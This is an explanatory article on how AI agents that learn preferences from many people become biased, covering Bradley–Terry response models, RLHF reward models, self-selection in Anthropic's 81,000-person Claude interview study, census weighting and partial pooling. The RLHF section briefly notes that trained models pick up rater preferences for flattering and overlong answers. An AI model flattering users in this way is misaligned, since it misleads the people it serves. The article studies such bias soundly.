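# How an AI agent that learns preferences from many people becomes biased, and what corrects it

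## How one agent estimates the preferences of many people

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them, letting them choose, or recording their ratings. Pollsters and market researchers mostly use questionnaires fixed in advance. An AI agent can question thousands of people, choose each new question based on the answers so far, and keep updating a single estimate of what the population prefers. Developers of language models use a related method when they have people compare a model's outputs and then train the model to produce more of what those people chose.

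Such an estimate can be wrong by chance, because the agent happened to reach some people and not others. This random error shrinks as the agent collects more answers, but systematic bias shifts the estimate in a consistent direction, and more answers of the same kind don't reduce it. Systematic bias often affects minority groups, meaning any smaller part of the population whose preferences differ from those of the larger part. These can include night-shift workers or people who dislike long answers from a chatbot.

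### The elicitation loop

The agent first chooses a question and the respondents, the people whose answers, choices or ratings it will receive. The question is often a pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options a person prefers. The agent interprets the answers using a response model, its assumption about how people's preferences produce their answers, including mistaken ones. An aggregation rule then combines many people's preferences into one score or decision. Sometimes the designers state this rule, as with a majority vote, and sometimes it is implicit in how they fit one model to everyone's answers. The agent acts on the result, for example by recommending a policy or writing a reply. It then asks again, and respondents may now be reacting to what it did.

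Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, divides the process into elicitation, learning, aggregation and decision, and bias can enter at any of these steps. Its chapter *Whose?* follows an imagined assistant for academic peer reviewers through all four. The designers collect most of their data from reviewers who write long reviews, who tend to be senior academics with time to spare. The assistant comes to suit them, so they use it more and supply still more data, while a postdoc who writes reviews at midnight finds it unhelpful and gradually stops using it. In the chapter's equations, the gap between the senior academics and the postdoc grows without limit, but only if quality rises more than proportionally with data. With diminishing returns, which are more usual in machine learning, the gap closes.

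Most current systems automate only part of the loop. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete versions. In each round, a fine-tuned language model predicts how people would answer each candidate question, and the agent picks the question whose answers it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about everything else (the "expected information gain"). A second network, which links people to their demographic traits and past answers, sorts them into clusters, and the agent questions the person at the centre of each cluster. The network then predicts everyone else's answers, and the agent treats these predictions as part of the record in the next round. On a large American election survey, with a tenth of the people questioned per round, this method predicted answers to unasked questions better than the strongest competing method, by 17.1% in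 relative terms after one round and 12.6% after four. However, the respondents were records from completed surveys, so nobody could refuse to answer, and the agent made no decisions that affected anyone.

*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) accounts for people who decline to answer. Its system holds a large set of guesses about the population's preferences and, after each answer, gives more weight to the guesses under which that answer was likely. To choose the next question, it multiplies the information expected from an answer by the chance of getting one. But that chance depends only on how many options the question lists, and the estimate doesn't change when no answer comes, so the system treats a non-answer as carrying no information about preferences. If most of the people who don't answer belong to one group, the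 agent keeps refining an estimate of everyone else's preferences. Fukuda and Inoue tested the method in simulations where the whole population had a single set of preferences, so this bias could not arise.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a comparison, the agent needs some view of how often people pick the option they actually like less. The standard response model for this is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person chooses x over y depend on the difference between u(x) and u(y), the values that the person places on the two options:

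P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

When the two values are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the difference grows. The parameter β (beta) sets how closely choices follow values. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y. The person chooses x 50% of the time with β = 0, about 73% with β = 1, and more than 99% with β = 5.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses β to measure a person's rationality. Instead of setting β = 1 for everyone, it gives each person their own value, which the agent knows in advance. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), the agent must estimate β. It chooses whom to ask by weighing the cost of a query against the information it provides, without considering whether every group is consulted.

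Assuming the same β for everyone can systematically bias the agent's estimates, because comparisons only let it estimate the product of β and the difference in value. For example, people who answer in their second language may make more mistakes, so that their β is 0.5 while the agent assumes 1. When two options differ in value by 1, these people choose the better one 62% of the time, and the agent infers a difference of 0.5. It mistakes their frequent errors for weak preferences, and more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this.

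The model also assumes that a stable u exists and that choices express it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many of the answers paid annotators give to complex, value-laden questions represent no genuine preference, and that developers should address this before working out how to combine the answers. The Stanford textbook's chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that records its owner eating crisps whenever they are available. The owner may well want to eat better and be giving in to habit. An agent that fits u to those choices has learned something about the owner, but perhaps not what the owner would want it to act on.

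### Reward models and RLHF

A language model has too many possible outputs to ask people about each one, so developers replace u with a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people will like an output. They adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probability to the choices that people made. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

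In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of the loop on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared video clips of one or two seconds, and the system fitted a reward function to their choices. The agent trained on that function while contractors compared new clips. The system chose pairs of clips on which several reward predictors disagreed, which made performance worse on some tasks. The response model included a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, so it never predicted a preference stronger than 95%. The researchers still chose the contractors. They also told them the goal of each task, which left little room for differences of taste.

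*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model and the language model together as choices arrive, and uses the reward model's uncertainty to select which pairs of responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched conventional RLHF trained on 200,000. All the choices came from one simulated rater, a larger reward model whose scores were converted into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper therefore shows how to learn one rater's preferences from fewer choices. If many people made the choices instead, a reward model with no input for who is choosing would have to give each response the same score for everyone.

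Some faults in the data appear in every group of raters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several that pass easily to the trained model, including preferences for long answers, flattering answers, and answers that open well. Hiring more raters with the same habits would not remove these faults.

### Bias and random error

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 800 belong to a majority group and 200 to a minority group. In the majority, 560 people (70%) want proposal X, as do 40 people (20%) in the minority. True support is therefore 600 in 1,000, or 60%.

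Now suppose that half the majority and a fifth of the minority answer the agent's question. It hears from 400 majority members, 280 of them in favour, and from 40 minority members, 8 of them in favour. The agent therefore estimates support at 288 out of 440, or 65.5%. Everyone who answered was honest and typical of their group. The error comes entirely from self-selection, because people chose whether to answer and majority members chose to do so more often.

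If the same question goes to a city of 100,000 with the same make-up and response rates, the agent gets 44,000 answers and again estimates 65.5%. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 4.4 percentage points to 0.4, so the agent becomes more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, use an exact formula for this error:

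error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of answers, σ is the standard deviation of the preference across the population, and ρ is the correlation between giving an answer and holding the view in question. In the example, a ρ of just under 0.1 is enough to make the 44,000 answers from the city of 100,000 only about as accurate as 80 answers from people picked at random.

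Bradley and colleagues found the same thing on a national scale. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 respondents was off by 4.2 points. The make-up of the Facebook sample explains part of the error for one week in March. People with no more than a high-school education were 39% of adults but 21% of the sample, even after the survey's own weighting, and they were vaccinated less often than college graduates.

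Much smaller correlations can make a sample far less informative when the population is large. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US presidential election, before any weighting to match the result. Among confirmed voters, the correlation between responding and voting for Donald Trump was about −0.003. Chooi calculated that, for estimating Trump's share, the survey's 4,035 Californians were only as informative as 13 random respondents, and its 88 people from Wyoming as informative as 17. These state figures include respondents who did not vote, so they mix the effects of turnout and non-response, but California's larger sample was still no more informative than Wyoming's.

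Bradley and colleagues present ρ as a measure of bias from every source. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their work, objects that ρ does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number can rate a survey for every purpose, such as following a trend. Those other errors would mislead an agent even if the whole town answered. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) draws on survey research to list some of them, including people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes and their preference for the first or last item in a list.

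### What counts as unbiased

Whether an estimate is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. At least three standards are possible: the estimate should match the population average, each group should influence it in proportion to its size, or it should be equally accurate for each group. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The agent's estimate in the example is 5.5 percentage points above the population average. Weighting each group's answers by its share of the town would bring the estimate back to 60%, but only because the people who answered were typical of their group. An agent that stores only the average, even a correct one, cannot tell what the minority wants, because support would also be 60% if three quarters of the majority and nobody in the minority wanted X, or if half the majority and the entire minority did.

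A group's influence is proportional to its size when its answers contribute to the estimate in proportion to its share of the population. The minority makes up 20% of the town but supplied only 9% of the answers. If each majority respondent completed ten comparisons and each minority respondent completed two, the minority's share of the data would fall to 2%. Counting every comparison equally gives the most weight to whoever has the most time, which is the default that Stanford warns against.

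Equal accuracy depends on how far the estimate is from what each group actually wants. If the agent uses a single estimate for everybody, 65.5% is 4.5 points from the majority's true 70% and 45.5 points from the minority's 20%. Correcting the estimate to 60% makes the average right, but the estimate is then 10 points off for the majority and 40 points off for the minority. It is therefore less accurate for 800 of the 1,000 people and still very inaccurate for the other 200.

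Separate tallies would fix this, since the 40 minority answers show 20% support. But with so few answers, the margin of error is about 12 points, against 4.5 for the majority. This error is random and would shrink with more answers, but to make the two margins equal, the agent has to question a larger share of the minority than of the majority. Ding and colleagues report a related gap in their system. When it questioned a tenth of people per round, it predicted 48.8% of answers correctly overall after four rounds, but 32.2% for the 5% of people whose predictions stood to gain most from real answers. When it questioned half the people, accuracy for that 5% rose to 56.1%, above the overall 50.7%. Because they selected the 5% for this potential gain, some of the improvement comes from the selection itself.

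An agent that acts on an average of votes ignores how much people care. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that serves many people with differing payoffs and tries to maximise the sum. If each of the 600 supporters of X gains 1 from it and each of the 400 opponents loses 2, X wins the vote but lowers the total payoff by 200. The Bradley–Terry model cannot recover the size of these payoffs from comparisons alone, because it cannot separate a strong preference from a high β. If the agent asks people directly how much they care, anyone who knows it is adding up payoffs has a reason to exaggerate.

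## Anthropic's AI interviews and the people who did not answer

In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to an interview, conducted by Claude, about what they want from AI. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had answered, in 70 languages, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes this as the largest and most multilingual qualitative study (one that collects people's views in their own words) ever conducted. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible, since the biggest earlier projects had about 60,000 participants at most.

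An AI agent therefore handled most of the elicitation, from asking the questions to interpreting the answers. But only people who already used Claude could take part, so this very large study also had a self-selected sample.

### The interviews and their results

Anthropic calls the tool Anthropic Interviewer. Researchers set the goals of a study, and Claude drafts an interview guide for them to revise. Claude then holds each conversation, choosing follow-up questions based on what the person writes. In the December study, Claude also categorized the answers. One classifier, a version of Claude with instructions for sorting text, assigned each interviewee's main hope to a single category. Another recorded every concern, so one interview could count towards several categories of concern.

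The most common hope was what Anthropic calls "professional excellence" (18.8%), handing routine tasks to AI to concentrate on more valuable work. Personal growth and wellbeing came next (13.7%), followed by help with organising daily life (13.5%) and more free time (11.1%). When asked, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they hoped for. The leading concerns were unreliable output (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% of interviewees raised no concern.

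Claude also rated the attitude towards AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, and 67% of interviewees scored 5 or more. Anthropic first reported this as the share of "people" worldwide who view AI positively. On 19 March 2026, the day after publication, it changed the sentence to say that 67% of "interviewees" expressed net positive sentiment. The interviews can't support a claim about people worldwide, because the interviewees were not a random sample. Treating them as one gives a margin of error of only 0.3 percentage points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

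Anthropic gives the number of interviews in each region to the nearest thousand:

| Region | Interviews | Negative about AI | Concerned about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
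| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Central Asia | rounds to 0 | 31.1% | 15.9% |

The "negative" column's average of 33% and the 67% positive add up to 100%, so the column seems to include people whom Claude rated as neutral.

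North America and Western Europe supplied almost half the interviews. South Asia, where roughly a quarter of the world's people live, supplied about 6%. This imbalance has little effect on the overall negative share, because the regions differ so little. Giving all twelve regions equal weight would lower it only from 33% to 31%. A larger error could come from differences within each region between people who use Claude and people who don't. Anthropic suggests that early adopters may account for some of the enthusiasm in poorer countries.

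### Who could answer

Anthropic's report says that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but the study's announcement, Anthropic (2025), limited participation to people on the Free, Pro and Max plans who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. These people might see a pop-up in Claude asking them to take part. To be interviewed, a person had to have an account, see the invitation during one particular week, and be willing to spend 10 to 15 minutes talking to an AI. Someone who had tried Claude, found it useless and stopped using it was eligible but unlikely to see the pop-up.

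Two participants posted their transcripts online, as *anthropic research subject #80,508* and *what the ai*. The first question in both interviews was what the person had last used an AI chatbot for, which someone who avoids chatbots could not have answered.

Anthropic's report acknowledges that the interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. A later Anthropic analysis of the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds that the interviewees had personal accounts and chose to respond, so they might be more likely to think that the benefits of AI go to people like themselves.

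Anthropic's interviews included only people who use AI, so there are no answers from non-users to reweight. The Facebook vaccine survey did have some answers from the people it under-represented.

### What a sample of users would have reported

Another Anthropic study shows how much this can matter. For the Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state, and weighted the answers to match the Census. Of the respondents, 64% were worried about job losses from AI, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation (Anthropic, 2026).

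This 64% isn't comparable with the 22.3% of interviewees who raised jobs and the economy. The interviewees had to think of their concerns themselves, whereas YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked them to flag the ones that concerned them and rate how worried they were. YouGov counted any answer from "somewhat worried" upwards. Many people will tick a worry on a list that they wouldn't have brought up, so the figures would differ even if the same people had taken part in both studies.

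Users and non-users did, however, answer the same question in the survey. Of the people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who don't use AI at all. If YouGov had questioned only the daily users, it would have reported 54% instead of 64%, and questioning more of them would not have reduced this 10-point error.

Anthropic's interviewees probably also included many lighter users. A sample of all users would understate worry by less than a sample of daily users at work, but would still understate it. The overall 64% is an average of users and non-users, and non-users are above it, so users as a whole must be below it. If daily users at work are the least worried group, the figure for all users would be between 54% and 64%. Anthropic's finding that worry falls steadily as use increases supports that assumption.

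The error could also change what a reader concludes. Among people who use AI daily at work, 46% worry about becoming dependent on it for thinking, compared with 62% of those who never use it there. A sample of these daily users would have suggested that most people don't have this worry, when 56% of Americans do. It would still have correctly ranked job losses as the more common fear. On other questions the bias almost disappears. About 6% of Americans use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and 74% of them want the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. But a researcher with a sample of only users couldn't tell from it which answers were close to the public's and which were 10 points off.

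Weighting by education could make the estimate worse, because the difference between users and everyone else here is tied to using AI, not to education. The 6% who use AI most are more likely than other Americans to have been to college. Across the whole survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than people with no more than a high-school education. If the same is true among daily users, reducing the weight of graduates to match the Census would push the estimate below 54%, further from the 64% it should be approaching.

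Anthropic also could not have worked out the views of non-users from trends among the interviewees. In the economics analysis, the more AI had sped up people's work, the more they worried about their own jobs, though people whom AI had slowed down were also more worried. Interviewees in the quarter of occupations where Claude does the largest share of tasks mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the lowest quarter. In the survey, people with no experience of AI worry most, but an agent that saw only these interviews might well predict that they worry least. The two findings are compatible because people in jobs exposed to AI don't necessarily use it often, and people who fear job losses in general don't necessarily fear for their own jobs.

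This also casts some doubt on one of Anthropic's explanations for the regional results. The company suggests that people in poorer regions may worry less about jobs because they don't yet see AI in their daily work. But among Americans, people with no AI in their daily lives were more worried than those who had it. The explanation could still be right for other countries, but interviewing only users can't settle that.

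The Public Record also has a selection problem. YouGov recruits from an online panel, so it misses people who are not on the internet and people who never sign up for surveys. The 64% figure is a better estimate than 54%, but it is still too low if the people YouGov misses are more wary of AI than the panel's members.

### Question order and follow-up questions

Claude asked about the person's last use of a chatbot, then asked what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life. Later, it asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or to their values. Anthropic accepts that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive, and that they may have put less effort into the later answers. Anthropic left out people who didn't answer the question about concerns. The wording probably mattered too, because people are likely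 to answer a question about help in "your life" with personal hopes. This may be one reason only 9.4% of interviewees named a change to society, such as curing disease, as their main hope.

Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't explain everything. Across five pairs of benefits and harms, people who hoped for the benefit were 1.6 to 3 times as likely to fear the matching harm. Those who valued emotional support from AI, for example, were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic says that if the order had produced these links, they should all be about equally strong. This is a reasonable defence of the links, but it doesn't apply to the 67%. Asking about hopes first could have made every transcript slightly more positive without changing the differences between the pairs. Asking a random half of the interviewees about concerns first would have measured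 the effect directly.

A harder problem is that the number of people counted under "professional excellence" and "time freedom" depends partly on when the interviewer stops asking follow-up questions. Claude assigned each person only one main hope. Many people began by saying that they wanted to be more productive, but when Claude asked what this would make possible for them, some gave a different answer, such as more time with their family. Anthropic takes the second answer to be the underlying hope. That may be right, since people often mention the means before the end. But almost anyone who is asked why they want to finish work faster will eventually mention family, health or rest.

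An interview can also change the preference it is meant to measure. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults, some of whom discussed immigration and tariffs with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Those who talked to the chatbot gave more thoughtful answers than those who filled in a standard survey, but explaining their reasons seemed to make their opinions slightly more extreme.

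### The effect of an AI interviewer

People adjust their answers to whoever is asking. In 2024, 14% of people interviewed in person for Britain's Skills and Employment Survey said they were dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% in a parallel web survey, according to a Financial Times column in The Irish Times. Francis Green, who works on the survey, attributes the gap to people wanting to look good in front of another person.

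An AI interviewer might avoid this. Fast Company Middle East reports on trials by the economist Xavier Jaravel, who used AI to interview French voters and to ask people what gives their lives meaning. Half of the participants said they would rather do their next interview with an AI, about 15% preferred a human, and the rest had no preference. Many said they felt less judged. But all the participants had agreed to be interviewed by an AI, so the 15% is weak evidence of how many people would refuse.

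After its first trial, with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic noted that participants knew an AI was interviewing them about their use of AI, and that this could have changed their answers. In that trial, 65% of participants said AI's main role in their work was helping them rather than doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks fit that description. Anthropic lists a wish to give acceptable answers as one possible cause of the gap, but the conversations came from a different group of people, so the gap isn't a clean measure of misreporting.

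The most careful test of what a chatbot adds to a questionnaire comes from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to one of three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their occupation. The first version had fixed questions. In the second, a chatbot put each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. In the third, the chatbot asked people to expand on or clarify their answers. The survey ran in July 2024, and the chatbot used a model from the GPT-3 family, several generations behind the Claude models of December 2025.

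Asking people to say more made their answers to the opinion questions more specific and better explained. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Barari and colleagues also compared the words in each follow-up answer with the words everyone else had used. The follow-ups made the answers longer, but their vocabulary was no more distinctive than before, and sometimes less so. People were mostly adding things that others in the sample had already said. For an agent that estimates what a population wants, longer interviews with the same people may therefore add little, and they can't make up for people who are missing.

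The follow-up questions also lengthened the average interview from 3 minutes to 6 and made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to quit after the first question. In total, 43 people abandoned the fixed questionnaire, and 88 abandoned the chatbot version that lost more people. The researchers did not find that some groups quit more than others, which would have been another source of self-selection.

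Nesta, a British innovation foundation, did find differences between groups, though in much smaller and less formal trials. Nesta's *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes almost 200 chatbot interviews. Many answers were only a few words long, and the researchers felt one interview by a human could yield as many insights as dozens by the chatbot. Some participants treated the interview as a test and looked up answers with ChatGPT. Nesta also warned that the method could exclude people who lack the technology or feel nervous about AI.

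Later trials went better, partly because people could reply by voice message. Mallory Durran, Nesta's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that people who answered in a language other than English said far more than they had in face-to-face interviews. People who were sceptical of AI still tended to give short answers. Durran gave no figures. A related test, Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups*, found that parents in London generally regarded the chatbot as safe and non-judgemental. However, it involved only five parents, who discussed how they would feel about sensitive questions without having to answer them.

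If Durran's observation holds more widely, it affects studies that count the concerns people mention, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic's interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average, but a sceptic who answers in one sentence has less room to raise several, so Claude will record fewer worries for them than for an enthusiast who writes three paragraphs. The study would then underestimate sceptics' worries both because few sceptics took part and because those who did said less. The effect is reversed for second-language speakers, and an AI interviewer could correct a bias that human interviewers introduce.

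### Letting AI classify the answers

Interviews on this scale produce more text than a small research team can read, so a model has to turn it into numbers. Anthropic's results show how much those numbers depend on the model's instructions. Claude found that 26.7% of interviewees were concerned about unreliability when it classified their answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it looked for the same concern anywhere in the interview, in the context of making decisions.

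In the economics analysis, Claude also guessed people's occupation and career stage from passing remarks, because the interview never asked about them. It could infer a career stage for only about half of them. Anthropic warns that these guesses may be wrong and recommends checking the results with surveys that ask directly.

NORC's experiment suggests that showing people the category a model has chosen and letting them correct it catches too few mistakes. When the chatbot named a category for someone's preferred news source, respondents accepted it 93% of the time, but human coders who read the same kind of answers agreed with only 61% of the chatbot's choices. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to 10–40% of answers, depending on the question. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to accept a suggested answer even when it doesn't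 fit. The effect on the totals was limited, since category shares were strongly correlated across versions of the survey and people who rejected a category usually picked a similar one.

Newer models classify more accurately. The NORC paper cites recent evaluations in which language models sorted open survey answers correctly 91% to 94% of the time. But average accuracy can hide differences between groups. Suppose that 20% of the speakers of two languages mention surveillance as a concern, and that the classifier recognises 90% of these mentions in the first language and 60% in the second. It would report 18% for the first language and 12% for the second, and more interviews would only make this false regional difference look more certain. To rule this out in a study with 70 languages, speakers of each language would need to code a sample of the interviews by hand. Nesta coded 120 of 200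 chatbot interviews by hand and used Google's NotebookLM for the other 80. It lists invented quotations and false positives among the known risks of such tools.

The Financial Times column objects to the whole approach, arguing that if AI both conducts and reads the interviews, researchers get a smooth summary and lose touch with what people said, which was the reason for interviewing them. A critic quoted by Fast Company Middle East thinks that in-depth interviews by humans with a selected group are usually more meaningful. Anthropic's researchers did analyse the results and check the published quotations by hand, but they can have read only a fraction of the 80,508 transcripts, and Claude picked out the quotations.

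Experiments give some support to both sides. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) found that chatbot interviews rarely captured people's specific motives or personal examples, and that language models and humans often disagreed about how rich an answer was. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) randomly assigned participants to human or AI interviewers with the same questions about politics. The AI collected data of comparable quality, but the study was small and included only university students.

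The best argument for AI interviews is that they can turn up answers nobody thought to list. YouGov's respondents could choose only from the 17 hopes and 20 harms Anthropic had listed, while the interviewees could describe anything. One mute person in Ukraine, for example, had built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends, which is hard to imagine as an option on a questionnaire. Such interviews can show an agent which preferences exist, but to estimate how common those preferences are, the agent has to ask people who would never have opened the chatbot whether they share them.

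## Census weighting and simulated respondents as substitutes for missing people

When too few people from a group answer, an agent can give more weight to the answers it has, or have a language model guess what the others would have said. Both are much cheaper than finding the missing people. HUMAINE, a project that ranks language models by how much people like talking to them, weights its results to match the census. In September 2026 Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*, a test of simulated respondents.

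### How HUMAINE compares language models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 language models. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. They recruited from 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Most people belonged to several groups.

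Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities, such as communication style. An algorithm selected pairs of models whose results were hard to predict and ran a separate tournament for each group. Every group therefore supplied a similar number of comparisons, from 1,848 to 2,636, however small its share of the population.

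To turn the choices into scores, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. The advantage η (eta) of model A over model B for a particular person is

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB)/√3

Here θ (theta) is a model's general score, and u is the sum of three adjustments, for the person's age band, ethnic group and politics. A positive age adjustment means people in that age band like the model more than other people do. The chance that the person prefers A is e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), and the chance of a tie is ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν), where ν (nu) sets how common ties are.

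### Differences between HUMAINE's groups

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But rankings differed between groups, most of all by age. A model's rank within an age band differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, Gemini came first in both countries, while Magistral ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A company that collected ratings mainly from young Americans would have chosen Magistral, and collecting more ratings from them would not have changed that choice.

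Ranks can exaggerate differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so a tiny change in score could move a model several places. But this is also true of the ranks within ethnic and political groups, which had similar numbers of comparisons, so it doesn't explain why age had about twice the effect.

Older participants also declared ties more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest. Petrova and colleagues interpret this as indecision, but it may also distort the scores, because ν is the same for every group. The formula makes ties most likely when η is close to 0. If older people are just quicker to call a tie, the model will underestimate how much difference they see between chatbots. Assuming the same β for people who make mistakes at different rates causes a similar error.

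### How post-stratification works

Post-stratification reweights answers so that each group counts according to its share of the population. The agent first divides the population into groups whose sizes it knows, usually from a census. It then averages the answers within each group, multiplies each average by the group's population share W, and adds the results:

estimate = W₁ × mean₁ + W₂ × mean₂ + …

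For the hypothetical town, this gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, the true support for proposal X. Each minority answer now counts 2.5 times as much as each majority answer.

HUMAINE weights the adjustments instead of the raw answers. For each language model, it averages the age adjustments, weighting each age band by its share of the population, and does the same for ethnicity and politics. It then adds the three averages, divided by √3, to the model's general score. Neither country's census records which party people support, so the political shares must come from another source.

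The calculation works for the town because the 40 minority members who answered were typical of the other 160. Suppose instead that 18 of the 40 (45%) wanted X, while true support in the minority was still 20%. Perhaps people who work nights oppose X and were asleep when the agent called. The weighted estimate would then be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%, or 5 points too high. In general, the error that remains after weighting is

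error = W₁ × (respondents' mean₁ − true mean₁) + W₂ × (respondents' mean₂ − true mean₂) + …

This formula doesn't include the number of answers. The minority now has the right amount of influence, but the answers of its day-shift workers are used to represent the whole group.

HUMAINE could have the same problem. Its participants over 55 do paid studies on Prolific, so they are used to computers, and they agreed to spend about 15 minutes talking to chatbots. If other people their age find chatbots confusing and would prefer simpler answers, giving these participants more weight won't reveal it.

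Dividing people into narrower groups helps only if the agent can identify the trait that separates those who answer from those who don't. It also needs data on how common that trait is, and answers from some people who have it and some who don't. HUMAINE doesn't yet divide people by education or gender, and censuses don't measure how many people avoid chatbots.

Narrower groups also contain fewer respondents. Combining HUMAINE's age, ethnic and political groups would produce 36 categories in the US and 60 in the UK, and some, such as Asian supporters of Reform UK aged 55 and over, would be nearly empty. HUMAINE avoids this by adding up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. This assumes that a person's preferences are the sum of what is typical of each of their three groups, so the model can't represent any preferences specific to the combination.

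### What partial pooling gains and costs

A few unusual answers can shift a small group's average a long way. Partial pooling steadies the estimate by pulling it towards the overall mean, and it pulls harder when the group has fewer answers:

estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of answers from the group, σ² is the variance of individual answers within a group, and τ² is the variance of the groups' true means around the overall mean. A group's average gets less weight when people within the group disagree a lot (large σ²) and more weight when the groups differ a lot from each other (large τ²).

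Suppose a group has given 25 answers with a mean of 0.8, the overall mean is 0.5, and σ²/τ² is 25. Then w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.65. If the overall mean comes from so many answers that its error is negligible, the variance of the estimate is w², or a quarter, of the variance of the group's average, which halves the standard error. But the estimate is biased, because if the group's true mean is 0.8, repeated samples of 25 people would give an estimate of 0.65 on average.

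With these numbers, partial pooling reduces the expected squared error for any group whose true mean is within about 1.7τ of the overall mean, or 17 percentage points if τ is 0.1. If the true means follow a normal distribution, about 92% of groups benefit, and the average squared error across all groups falls by half. Pooling increases the expected error for the other 8%, which are the groups least like the rest. For a group with a true mean of 0.8, the expected squared error is 2.5 times what it would be without pooling.

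This bias shrinks as the group gives more answers, unlike the bias from self-selection. With 225 answers and the same average, w would be 0.9 and the estimate 0.77. Thousands more answers from other groups would barely reduce the bias.

HUMAINE partially pools its group adjustments and estimates τ from the data, but it starts by assuming that τ is small. Under that assumption, a person's age band would typically move their chance of preferring one of two equally good models from 50% to only about 53%. The age differences were strong enough to show up despite this assumption, which makes them more convincing. The smaller differences between ethnic groups are harder to interpret, because partial pooling may have shrunk them.

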